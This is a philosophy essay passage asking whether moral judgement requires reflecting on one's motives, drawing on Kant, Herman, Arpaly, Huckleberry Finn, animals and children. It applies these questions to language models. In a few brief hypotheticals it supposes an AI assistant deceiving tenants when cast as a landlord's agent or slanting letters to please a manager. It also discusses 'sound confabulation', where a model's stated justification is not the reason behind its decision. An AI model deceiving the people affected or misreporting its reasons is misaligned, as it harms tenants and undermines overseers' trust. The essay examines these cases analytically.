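Bagnoli (2025), in *Kant's Empowering Conception of Hybrid agency*, draws on Kant's remark that human beings are animals capable of reason who can make themselves into rational animals. On her reading, reason is a capacity that people have a duty to exercise. This explains the second half of the Kantian's answer. A clerk who sends the false letter without thinking, unlike a mail-merge program, has neglected something he owed the tenant.

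### Duty as a limiting condition

The ability to reflect matters only if it affects how people act even when they aren't using it. Otherwise it would be as irrelevant to the friend's verdict as her ability to speak French.

Barbara Herman, an American philosopher, suggested in 1981 that the motive of duty works mainly as a limiting condition on other motives. Course notes from Pomona College compare it to a concern for economy, which can lead someone buying a new car to reject an expensive one they like if a cheaper one would do everything they need. But a concern for economy doesn't make anyone buy a car they don't want, while duty can move a person to act without any other motive.

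Herman illustrates the need for a limit with a sympathetic man who sees someone struggling with a heavy load, which is art stolen from a museum. If sympathy is his only guide, he will help the thief. The Pomona notes object that a sympathetic person might also think of the thief's victims, and that people have done horrible things because they thought it was their duty. Both points are fair. A limiting condition gives people a reason to ask whether they are about to do wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will answer correctly.

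Marcia Baron developed a similar view in *Kantian Ethics Almost without Apology* (1995), which Stark reviews in *An Unapologetic Defense of Kant's Ethics* (1998). Baron says that duty is a person's primary motive when they tell the truth though they would rather lie. It is a secondary motive when they act on some other wish but govern their overall conduct by a commitment to doing what is right.

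The clerk might write thirty accurate letters a week because he wants to please his manager. He thinks of duty only when the manager asks for a false letter, and he refuses for that reason. If he would also have refused to falsify any of the other thirty, then in a sense duty governed those too. Similarly, a lifeguard who watches the swimmers is guarding them even if she never has to leave her chair.

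It is less clear that the clerk was watching. As Stark describes Baron's view, a person acts from duty as a secondary motive only if they first determine that the action is right. On this view, someone who helps a friend from unreflective sympathy has not fulfilled the duty to help. If the view requires a separate check before each action, the parity argument applies again, because people don't seem to check most of what they do. The Kantian needs a looser version, in which the commitment is always present but the person checks only when something seems wrong.

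Stark also objects that arrogance can pass the check as easily as sympathy. A man might make sure that helping his friend is right, then help because he is proud of his remarkable helping skills. This may not matter much for moral judgement, since an arrogant clerk can still see that a letter is false. But it shows that someone can check an action without closely examining their own motive, and the five conditions require them to examine it.

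Like the clerk's background commitment, the letting office's filter does nothing until a letter conflicts with the contract. The two differ only if the clerk could examine his commitment. So a limiting condition can explain how reflection governs conduct when the agent isn't reflecting, but it can't replace the ability to reflect.

### Noticing that there is something to check

The clerk won't check anything unless he notices that the letter raises a moral question. Herman thinks people notice such things by following what she calls rules of moral salience. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, explains that these rules pick out the morally important features of a situation but are not themselves moral rules. People acquire them through upbringing and moral training. A clerk who hasn't learned them may see only a routine letter and miss the lie that will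 cost a tenant her money.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, treats this kind of noticing as a step before practical judgement, since someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that someone who sees the behaviour as bullying rather than teasing already has some idea of what to do. The same seems true of the letter, since a clerk who sees it as a lie has already made most of the judgement.

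But if upbringing determines what people notice, it can also keep them from noticing what matters. Suppose the clerk has only ever heard the practice called "deposit recovery", as everyone in the office calls it. He could reflect for an hour on whether to carry out a deposit recovery and still miss what matters morally about it. Vaccarino Bremner suggests that people can correct this through what Kant calls reflective judgement, which finds a new concept or principle for a case that the existing ones don't fit. The Kantian capacity would then have to include the ability to revise one's sense of what is relevant. That is a lot to attribute to everyone, and Kilov and colleagues found that some language models are worse than people at picking out what matters in a cluttered case.

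### Habits one would defend if asked

Herman's later work, *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009), describes how moral norms can also shape what a person wants, so that a check is seldom needed. Hunger starts as mere agitation, and health, religion and manners shape it into a desire for particular foods. In the same way, a man who values his marriage may want a better job but never seriously consider one that would keep him away from home. Valuing his marriage has already shaped his ambition, so he doesn't weigh his wife against each vacancy.

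The clerk's wish to please his manager may have developed like this, so that it never extended to lying for him. He may also have a habit of checking the contract before he writes to a tenant. If asked why, he would say that tenants rely on what the office tells them. A Kantian could call this tacit endorsement, because the clerk has never examined the habit but would stand by it if he did.

Being ready to defend the habit isn't enough, since people in the choice blindness experiments also defended opinions that weren't theirs. Tacit endorsement must also mean that the clerk would change the habit if he found he had no good reason for it. Kant was wary of habit. Bagnoli quotes his complaint that rules and formulas, used mechanically, keep people immature, but adds that he thought a slow reform of habits could lead to a real change of mind. A Kantian can therefore count some habits as the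 clerk's own, but only those he could reconsider.

### What shows that someone can reflect

An unused capacity is hard to observe, so the usual evidence for it is that the person has used it on other occasions. We infer that a silent man can speak French, for example, because he spoke it last week. Herman (1997) uses this kind of evidence in *Moral Literacy*. She describes a man whose parents were psychologically abusive and who now treats the people closest to him with casual cruelty. He wins their trust, betrays it, and can't understand why his relationships go wrong. But he keeps his promises to most people and tells the truth most of the time, so he knows what a moral reason is and how to respond to one. Herman thinks that after a certain point others may expect him to notice the pattern and take their complaints seriously, and may blame him if he doesn't.

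The example helps explain how someone could be answerable for not reflecting, but it uses "can" in a very broad sense. Herman does not want to limit people's responsibility to what they are psychologically capable of at the time, and this man may be unable to see his own cruelty without years of help. Almost anybody can learn French in that sense. If people count as able to reflect whenever they could learn to do so with enough help, it will be hard to find anyone who lacks the ability.

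The Kantian needs an ability that a person already has and that an ordinary question or complaint can prompt them to use. People seem to have this to some extent. Telling them to think changed their answers in the experiments that PsyPost reported, and two of Royzman's students revised their views once they saw a conflict. But even philosophers with time to think were still influenced by the order in which they read two cases. The ability works better on some subjects than on others, and some people may lack it for the subject they most need to examine.

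If good conduct elsewhere is evidence that the cruel man can reflect on his cruelty, an artificial agent's sensible moral reasoning on many subjects should be some evidence that it can reflect too. Critics can fairly call this weaker evidence, because other people learned to respond to reasons in roughly the way we did, while a language model might have learned only to write as though it responded to them. That justifies asking for more evidence about the model, such as experiments on what drives its choices, but not requiring it to do something that people don't have to do.

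Herman also gives weight to the cruel man's pleasure in the distress he causes. She compares him with a woman who hurts people in similar ways out of obsessive anxiety and who may be at fault but isn't cruel. His pleasure is a sign that he acts from his own motives and idea of what is good. A language model may feel no pleasure and so may lack this sign, but what an agent goes out of its way to bring about can also be a sign of what it values.

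### Young children and people with severe impairments

If moral judgement requires the ability to reflect on one's motives, some people don't make moral judgements. A two-year-old doesn't have that ability yet, and some people with profound intellectual disabilities never will. *The problem of the Kantian line*, a paper on who counts as a person in Kant's ethics, explains why this troubles Kantians, who usually base the value of persons on rational self-government. That seems to imply that nobody has duties to small children. John Rawls thought he might have to give up his theory of justice if it could not account for duties to severely disabled people.

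Allen Wood and O'Neill propose that people should respect not only fully rational beings but also parts of rational nature and the conditions it depends on, wherever they occur. *The problem of the Kantian line* objects that this addresses who is owed moral treatment but not the other half of the problem, which is who is bound by morality. The proposal explains why adults may not use children for target practice, but not what would be wrong with children doing the same to adults.

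The distinction somewhat weakens the argument from impairment, because a Kantian can say that a man with a profound disability makes no moral judgements without implying that he matters any less. It would be a mistake to defend his moral standing by insisting that he must make such judgements.

Children are a harder case because they acquire the ability gradually. A four-year-old who says "that's not fair" when her brother gets the bigger slice may mean only that she wants it. If she says it when she gets the bigger slice herself, she seems to be judging, though she could hardly examine her motives in the way Korsgaard describes. Kant writes that even fairly young children feel the force of an upright action done without hope of reward. The Kantian must either deny that the girl judges or accept that the required ability is more modest than the five conditions suggest.

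The paper gives several reasons for treating children as persons before they become persons. They learn to take responsibility by practising, much as opera singers learn to sing, and nobody can tell exactly when they have learned. Their potential also makes them valuable, as an oyster is valuable shortly before its pearl is ready. But the paper concedes that potential justifies treating children as valuable, not as responsible. Potential also doesn't make a two-year-old's shout a judgement. If it did, a machine that developers could one day improve would already be making judgements.

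*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that artificial agents might have a moral status similar to that of infants and complex animals, which pursue purposes without being moral agents. This is an odd comparison of abilities. Infants can't explain anything, but they have feelings, which a language model may lack even though it can explain almost anything.

### Belonging to the human kind

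A critic of machines may reply that infants and severely impaired people belong to a kind whose normal members can reflect, while machines do not belong to such a kind. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher, used a similar argument in 1986 to defend experiments on animals. He held that human beings should not be tested one by one for the capacity for moral judgement.

The argument begs the question against machines if "kind" means the human species, because it then makes being human the qualification, regardless of whether one can reflect. It is also a strange argument for a Kantian, since Kant insists that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not merely human ones. If "kind" means any group whose normal members can reflect, the argument no longer begs the question, but then someone has to find out whether any artificial agents form such a group.

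Belonging to a kind can't show that a particular individual is making judgements. A woman in a coma is as human as anyone, and other people owe her as much as they owe anyone else, but she isn't making judgements.

### The dilemma

The standard of reflective endorsement excludes much of what people call moral judgement if it requires reflection on each occasion. Those who use it to exclude machines could instead require only a capacity for reflection, so that people's unreflective judgements still count. But then they can't exclude machines in advance, because whether an agent has that capacity depends on what it can do.

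On an intermediate reading, a verdict counts only if reflection governs it, even if reflection didn't produce it. This requires more than a general ability to reflect but less than constant reflection, and it may be the most plausible version of the standard. But it gives no grounds for excluding machines in advance either. Researchers can test whether a machine would keep its verdict when given a bad objection and drop it when given a good one, perhaps more easily than they can test this in a person.

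Some Kantians do want to settle the matter in advance. *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* (2023) makes the familiar argument that AI systems can't be moral agents because they are heteronomous. It adds that they shouldn't be moral agents anyway, because somebody else would have to choose their principles. The reply from upbringing applies here too, since, as Herman points out, a person's moral character starts to form before they can reflect.

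Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply similarly to doubts about the autonomy of artificial persons. They say these doubts apply equally to human beings, and that a conception of autonomy strict enough to exclude machines would be too demanding for both. In their view, an agent exercises the relevant capacity when it can articulate and defend its ends and revise them on reasonable grounds.

The dilemma allows a Kantian to say that today's language models lack the capacity. This empirical claim might be true, but it supports only the weak reading of premise 2, which covers the artificial agents that exist now and could become false as models improve.

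### Differences that might still exclude machines

Critics may try to escape the dilemma by pointing to another difference between people and machines, such as a stable identity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have one stable standpoint. A barrister can also argue either side, but she usually has a view of her own. Suppose an artificial assistant defends tenants when its instructions call it a housing adviser, deceives them when its instructions call it a landlord's agent, and identifies no conflict when shown what it wrote in each role. It would then be hard to say which principles were its own. But stability is a matter of degree, since people also behave differently in different roles, and developers try to give their models a consistent character.

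Identity over time also affects what an agent can be blamed for. Herman's cruel man ought to have noticed a pattern in his conduct over years. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh cannot notice that it has misled forty tenants since March, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing this, though it could still have noticed what was wrong with the letter in front of it.

Answerability to others looks more promising, because the Kantian's reply already mentions it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* reports that most philosophers think AI systems can't be held accountable, since they have no real goals and nobody can expect them to justify what they do. Bagnoli's account makes the requirement easier for people to meet, because it allows a person to claim responsibility for an action without accurate knowledge of their own mind. They do this by adopting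 a principle as their own and accepting that others may hold them to it.

But the critic can't rely on answerability without arguing in a circle. People are answerable for failing to reflect because they were able to reflect. To show that a machine isn't answerable in this sense, a critic must first show that it lacks this ability, which is the point in dispute. If "answerable" means only that others demand explanations and impose penalties, then whether the assistant is answerable depends on what tenants, courts and employers choose to do. A change in the law could then give the assistant a capacity without changing anything inside it.

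The most serious difference concerns self-initiated revision. Bagnoli argues that reflection lets people reorient themselves in ways that don't merely adapt to their circumstances. A clerk who has written misleading letters for years may lie awake one night, decide he can't keep doing it, and never write another. A language model usually examines its conduct because somebody asks it to, and revising its view in one conversation normally doesn't change the underlying network.

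This is a good reason to doubt that current models have the whole capacity, but its strength depends on what "self-initiated" means. If it means that nothing outside the agent caused the change, nobody has shown that people ever change in this way, and Bagnoli herself says that an observer can't infer a change of heart from a change in someone's habits. If it means that nobody prompted the change at the time, a machine could in principle meet the standard too. An assistant with a lasting memory might reread last month's letters while looking for a tenant's address, notice that it had been slanting the facts to suit the manager, and stop. It would have to stop because the letters were misleading, not because someone had trained it to produce a confession every month.

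## Whether moral judgement is possible without reflection

If moral judgement requires at least the capacity for reflection, an agent that could never examine its motives could never judge anything right or wrong. But the main theories of moral judgement don't mention this capacity. They disagree about what kind of mental state a moral judgement is, and each would lead researchers to look for something different in a machine.

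### Beliefs, attitudes and motives

Cognitivists hold that to judge the letter wrong is to believe that it is wrong, and that this belief can be true or false, like the belief that it is raining. People can believe that it is raining without examining their motives, so a cognitivist would need a special reason to require this of moral beliefs. A cognitivist would ask whether the letting office's artificial assistant has a state that works as a belief about wrongness. The state should depend on what the contract says, lead to further conclusions (perhaps that the office owes the tenant an apology), and disappear if the assistant learns that the contract supports the manager. Yu and colleagues found patterns inside language models that correspond to moral concerns and influence the models' answers. This is some evidence of such a state, but a model could represent unfairness without believing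 that a particular letter is unfair.

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. On older versions of the view, someone who judges the letter wrong disapproves of it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard treats judgements about what to do as plans, including plans for situations the person will never face. An assistant with a settled tendency to refuse false letters, even of kinds it hasn't met, has something like a plan. But it could have the same plan because false letters lead to lawsuits. Gibbard's account of *wrong* therefore brings in feelings. To judge an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms on which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. Someone can accept these norms without having the feelings, as when a man thinks a politician ought to feel guilty but feels little himself. So an expressivist could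 say that an assistant without feelings makes moral judgements, unless they think disapproval has to be felt.

Expressivists also need to distinguish moral disapproval from dislike. Simon Blackburn does this partly by considering attitudes to other people's attitudes. Someone who dislikes olives doesn't usually mind if others enjoy them, but someone who disapproves of deceiving tenants tends to want others to disapprove too. A person could have this attitude to others' attitudes without ever asking whether their own motives were good, though it may look like reflection.

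Motivational internalism, which both cognitivists and expressivists can accept, says that someone who judges that they ought not to send the letter has at least some motivation not to send it. Michael Smith's version allows exceptions for people who are being irrational, for instance through depression. If the assistant called the letter wrong and then drafted it as readily as any other, an internalist would say that it had never made the judgement, while an externalist could say that it had judged and didn't care. Snoswell and colleagues' observation that models understand moral concepts better than they act on them fits both descriptions. An internalist could accept occasional lapses, but would doubt that a model was making moral judgements if what it said about right and wrong never influenced what it did.

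None of these theories requires an agent to examine its motives. A Kantian can object that they all set too low a standard for moral judgement, but has to argue for a higher one.

### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers who doubt that morality depends on reflection often discuss an episode in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him for depriving Jim's owner of her property, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot, and says "He's white". He returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

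Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's dilemma over whether to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Huck has reasons only on the side of conscience, such as that Jim's owner never did Huck any harm, while on the other side he just feels sick when Jim praises him for keeping his promise. Bennett insists that sympathy is a feeling and not a moral judgement. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor sympathises with the child, but she may rightly judge that the doctor should examine it.

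The American philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks more highly of Huck. According to Clarke (2020) in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, she argued in 2002 and 2003 that Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person without being aware of it. If that is why he can't hand Jim over, he acts for the reason that makes his action right, and he deserves praise. Arpaly contrasts Huck with an imaginary extremist called Ron, who wants to kill a woman and spares her only because she, like him, is Jewish. Ron does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes it right.

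Even if Arpaly is right about Huck, the example doesn't refute premise 1. On her account, Huck's action deserves praise, but it goes against his mistaken judgement that he ought to turn Jim in. This supports the claim that people can act well without judging correctly. To support the claim that they can judge without reflecting, someone would have to show that Huck's unnoticed perception of Jim is itself a moral judgement.

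Huck's mistaken verdict looks like a better counterexample. Bennett says that Huck never thought to question the principles he picked up in Missouri, yet his belief that he has done wrong is clearly a moral judgement. But Huck does reflect to some extent. He notices his reluctance to betray Jim, condemns it as weakness and tries to overcome it, much as Cohen's Mafioso does with his wish to run away. A Kantian can add that Huck could have questioned his principles. Clarke thinks he could have, because abolitionists often crossed the river from Illinois, where slavery was illegal, and Huck already disapproves of selling members of enslaved families separately.

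Clarke's main evidence against Arpaly comes from the end of the novel. Jim is a prisoner on a farm, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape like those in Tom's favourite novels. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck shows no concern, which is hard to explain if he has recognised Jim as a person like himself. Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had grasped only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got, which would explain the lie just as well. Huck later decides that Jim must be "white inside", so he can make an exception for Jim without changing his mind about slavery.

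The same problem arises with machines. An artificial assistant that refuses to send a false letter may be responding to the deception, or to something that usually goes with deception, such as an angry tenant. To find out which, researchers would have to test it in situations very different from the first.

Clarke blames Huck's cruelty partly on his decision, after lying to the slave hunters, to stop worrying about right and wrong and "always do whichever come handiest at the time". Clarke concludes that people who give up conscious moral deliberation have almost no chance of discovering that their moral assumptions are wrong. That may be true, but such people can still make moral judgements, even if they make worse ones, just as an accountant who never checks her work is still doing sums.

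### The deliberation regress

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, argue that the ability to act for reasons does not depend on the ability to deliberate. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. For example, someone might deliberate about a decision because a lot of money is at stake. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, that person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, so they could never start. Since people do act for reasons, they must sometimes do so without deliberating.

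A review of *In Praise of Desire* finds this argument somewhat inconclusive, because regress arguments are hard to make work and opponents have several defences. One possible defence is that deliberation can begin without anyone choosing it, as when something odd about the manager's instruction makes the clerk stop and think. This stops the regress, but opponents who use it concede that people can respond to a reason before they deliberate.

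Another defence requires only that the clerk could have deliberated. Arpaly and Schroeder think this leads to the same regress, since the clerk would also have to be able to deliberate for reasons. This version is less damaging, because the clerk doesn't have to carry out an endless series of deliberations, only be able to carry out each one. But the defender still has to explain how deliberation that never takes place can make the clerk's action one that he does for a reason.

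Some philosophers hold that a person acts for a reason only if they recognise it as a reason and this recognition guides them. This requirement is meant to make the action the person's own, but it faces a similar difficulty. McAninch (2015) reports the worry that it leads to an endless series of acts of recognition, and names Korsgaard as one philosopher who accepts the requirement. Korsgaard could reply that recognising a reason needn't be an act. The clerk may just see that the contract matters, much as he sees that the light is on. But if people can see reasons this way, it is less obvious why they need to reflect in order to judge.

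A similar regress affects judging, which matters because a Kantian may object that these arguments are about acting, whereas premise 1 is about judging. To reflect on his motive, the clerk needs a standard, such as the principle that one shouldn't deceive people for personal advantage. Accepting that standard seems to be a moral judgement. If every moral judgement had to come from reflection, this one would have to come from earlier reflection, which would need a standard of its own. This regress concerns how anyone could make a first moral judgement, whereas Korsgaard's concerns what finally justifies a motive.

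Kantians might answer that the categorical imperative is part of reason, so nobody has to judge that it is correct before using it. Or they could say that people examine their standards one at a time while relying on the others. Either answer stops the regress, but the second implies that people judge by standards they haven't yet examined. The regress therefore counts against requiring reflection for every judgement, but not against requiring the ability to examine any one standard.

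### Whether second thoughts are freer or more reliable

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers expect too much of reflection. They worry that people's beliefs are unreliable or that people can't control their desires, and they hope reflection will solve the problem. But reflection consists of further mental states, which also have causes and can also be mistaken. If a clerk can't control his wish to please his manager, he doesn't necessarily control his opinion of that wish either. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands makes a similar point against the idea that animals lack control over their motives because they can't think about them.

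The experiments on dumbfounding, choice blindness and order effects support Kornblith on reliability, and so do some of Bennett's examples. Huck's sympathy guides him better than his considered view of what is right. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that it was glorious to keep one's human feelings while acting against them. According to Bennett, Himmler had such feelings and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, but he followed his principles. He might have killed fewer people if he had been less able to set aside his pity.

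Reflection can still help. A second proofreader who is no better than the first will still catch some mistakes if they don't both miss the same ones. The clerk may see the letter differently at home, where he isn't trying to please anybody. But his second thoughts won't help much if his fear of the manager affects them as much as it affected his first. The same applies to a language model that checks its own draft, since its training may have biased the draft and the check in the same way.

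On freedom, Korsgaard can reply that she claims that a person deciding what to do can't treat a desire as having already settled the matter, not that reflection lacks causes. Kornblith and Rowlands can then ask why a verdict about the desire should settle it any better. Korsgaard's best answer is that the person can defend a verdict, unlike a bare desire, with reasons. But on that answer, reflecting on the desire matters only if it makes such a defence possible.

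### Animals

Korsgaard denies that animals can act morally. Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, quotes her view that an animal's attitudes are invisible to it because they are "a lens through which she sees the world". On this view, a hungry dog sees a sausage as something to eat without seeing its own hunger as something to think about. It therefore has no reflective distance from its motives and can't evaluate them.

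In an experiment that Jules Masserman and colleagues published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain, but the chain also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most preferred to go hungry, and one stopped pulling for 12 days. According to Nelson, Rowlands thinks that animals can be moral subjects if they have moral emotions that function as reasons for what they do. If the monkey stopped because the other's pain distressed it, it could count as a moral subject. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Rowlands agrees with the philosopher Tom Sorell that moral behaviour requires acting for certain kinds of reason, but thinks that some animals do this. Korsgaard could accept that the monkey was moved by another's pain and still say that it couldn't ask whether the pain was a reason to stop.

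Nelson thinks that even Kantians should leave the question open. Kant reconciles freedom with causation by distinguishing the theoretical standpoint, from which scientists explain what people do, from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Nelson argues that Korsgaard's case against animal morality uses "rationality" in two senses. The rationality that makes someone morally responsible belongs to the practical standpoint, but the rationality that animals seem to lack is a psychological capacity, which belongs to the theoretical one. An animal's lack of that capacity doesn't prove that it lacks rationality in the practical sense.

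This is a good objection to a strict proof, but Korsgaard could settle for strong evidence. Nelson allows for this and uses the Kant scholar Patrick Frierson's idea of empirical markers, which are psychological signs that give some reason to regard a being as morally responsible. Without such markers, any being might be responsible. Nobody can prove that a sapling that kills its parent tree isn't guilty of murder, but nothing about the sapling suggests that it is. The ability to evaluate one's own reasons could be a marker, but Nelson prefers others, because identifying that ability in an animal would require fairly detailed knowledge of its maxims, and Kant doubted that people could know even their own.

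One of Nelson's preferred markers is the use of concepts. Smirnova and colleagues (2021) trained crows and amazon parrots to match cards by colour, shape or number. Without further training, the birds could then match cards by a relation. When shown a card with two different shapes, they tended to choose another card with two different shapes, even if the cards had no shape or colour in common. Nelson argues that this requires a concept of difference, which Kant thought no animal could have.

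Such markers may be less informative about a language model than about a crow. Unlike the crow, the model has been trained on thousands of explanations of what "different" means, written by people who have the underlying capacity, so it may display a marker whether or not it has that capacity too.

None of this shows that animals make moral judgements. A crow that matches two cards isn't judging that anything is wrong, and by Bennett's distinction the monkey's compassion, if that is what it was, is a feeling, not a moral judgement. Like Huck, the monkey at most acted for a moral reason without reflecting on it.

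### Learning to notice what matters

Children provide better evidence of judgement without reflection, because they can say what they think. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, cites research in which three- and four-year-olds from a range of cultures questioned adults' rules that seemed harmful or unfair, and gave the harm or unfairness as their reason for resisting. If a girl says her teacher's rule is unfair because it means one boy never gets a turn, she seems to be making a moral judgement on any of the three theories. She could make it by thinking about the rule and the boy, without considering her own motives.

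Railton describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable ability to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He thinks children acquire it mainly by learning, much as they learn a language without anyone teaching them its grammar. To predict what people will do, children have to form ideas of what those people want and believe. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from their behaviour, and in their second year they will try to help a stranger finish a task. On this account, moral learning uses the same general abilities as learning about causes and other minds. Semler's imagined robot, which changes its route to avoid injuring a bystander, would be sensitive to ethical concerns in this sense.

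Railton suggests that adults' quick verdicts draw on similar learning. Most students in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan say one should divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a horror of killing with one's own muscles. Railton therefore added a case without physical contact, in which beckoning to a man would lure him into the trolley's path and save the five. About 60% to 70% of the students said one shouldn't beckon. But 70% to 90% approved of waving the five workers off the track, even though another worker would see the gesture, step onto the track and die.

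Railton also asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had done these things. Most said that diverting the trolley or waving wouldn't affect their trust, but that they would trust the roommate less for pushing or beckoning. He proposes that people assess an action partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. If so, people who judge quickly can be responding to something that matters morally even if they can't say what it is, and a dumbfounded person may have a reason for their judgement.

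Railton admits that these polls weren't controlled experiments. The students may have trusted the roommate less because they had already decided that beckoning was wrong. If people do ask themselves "Could I see myself doing that?", a Kantian might call this a quick form of reflection. But imagining oneself doing something differs from asking whether one's motive for doing it is a good reason.

### An assistant that never questions its standards

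Suppose the letting office uses an artificial assistant that is sensitive in Railton's sense. It notices deception in forms it hasn't met before, objects because the tenant would lose her money, and withdraws the objection if the facts change. But it cannot ask whether its standards are right. If one of them were that tenants who have paid late are not entitled to the truth, no argument could lead the assistant to reconsider it.

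In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an external prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. They called this a "mind-less morality" and proposed that such agents could be accountable, meaning that people might correct or delete them, without being responsible for what they do. These criteria may be useful for deciding which systems to monitor. But they don't require a system to judge anything, so a sufficiently adaptable e-mail filter could meet them.

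Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for language models that make morally important decisions. They are moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted moral principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness (recognising reasonable disagreement), systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Brophy assumes that these models are not moral agents, and compares them to an actor playing a virtuous person. This doesn't worry him as long as the actor reliably acts as a virtuous person would.

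The unquestioning assistant could do well on many of these criteria. It might even be corrigible, since its developers could notice the rule about late payers and train it out. But it would fail on moral imagination, which ideally includes criticising flawed norms. In Brophy's example, a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim, though ideally it would approve despite those texts. So even a list that sets aside inner understanding includes the ability to challenge accepted standards.

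Brophy requires less of explanations. He accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which a model gives a good justification for its decision, but not the one that produced it. That may be enough for someone checking whether the decision was defensible, but it doesn't show that the model judged for the reason it gave, or that it would deserve Arpaly's kind of praise.

Railton's definition of sensitivity doesn't clearly exclude the unquestioning assistant, but his wider proposal does. He thinks machines should be capable of self-criticism and shouldn't pursue whatever goals people give them without question. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he says that any decent ethics for AI must allow for correction. Average moral opinion has changed a great deal in the last 200 or 300 years, and he thinks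 it could still improve.

Whether the assistant makes moral judgements is harder to decide. A cognitivist could say that it does, if it has the right beliefs. Sparks would say that it doesn't, because it can't wonder whether its standards are right. His requirement has some force. A woman who has never doubted her village's code can still judge that robbing a widow is wrong. But suppose nothing could make her see the point of asking whether the code was right, not even learning that the elders had invented it to enrich themselves. One might then suspect that by "wrong" she only meant "against the code".

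Even if Sparks is right about this, it doesn't follow that moral judgement requires self-reflection. Railton's three-year-olds questioned a rule by thinking about whom it harmed. A Kantian may reply that questioning a standard one acts on is the same as questioning one's own motive. That is plausible when an agent is deciding what to do itself, but not when it is judging a letter that someone else has sent. An assistant could think only about tenants and lies, not about itself, and conclude that tenants who pay late are still entitled to the truth.
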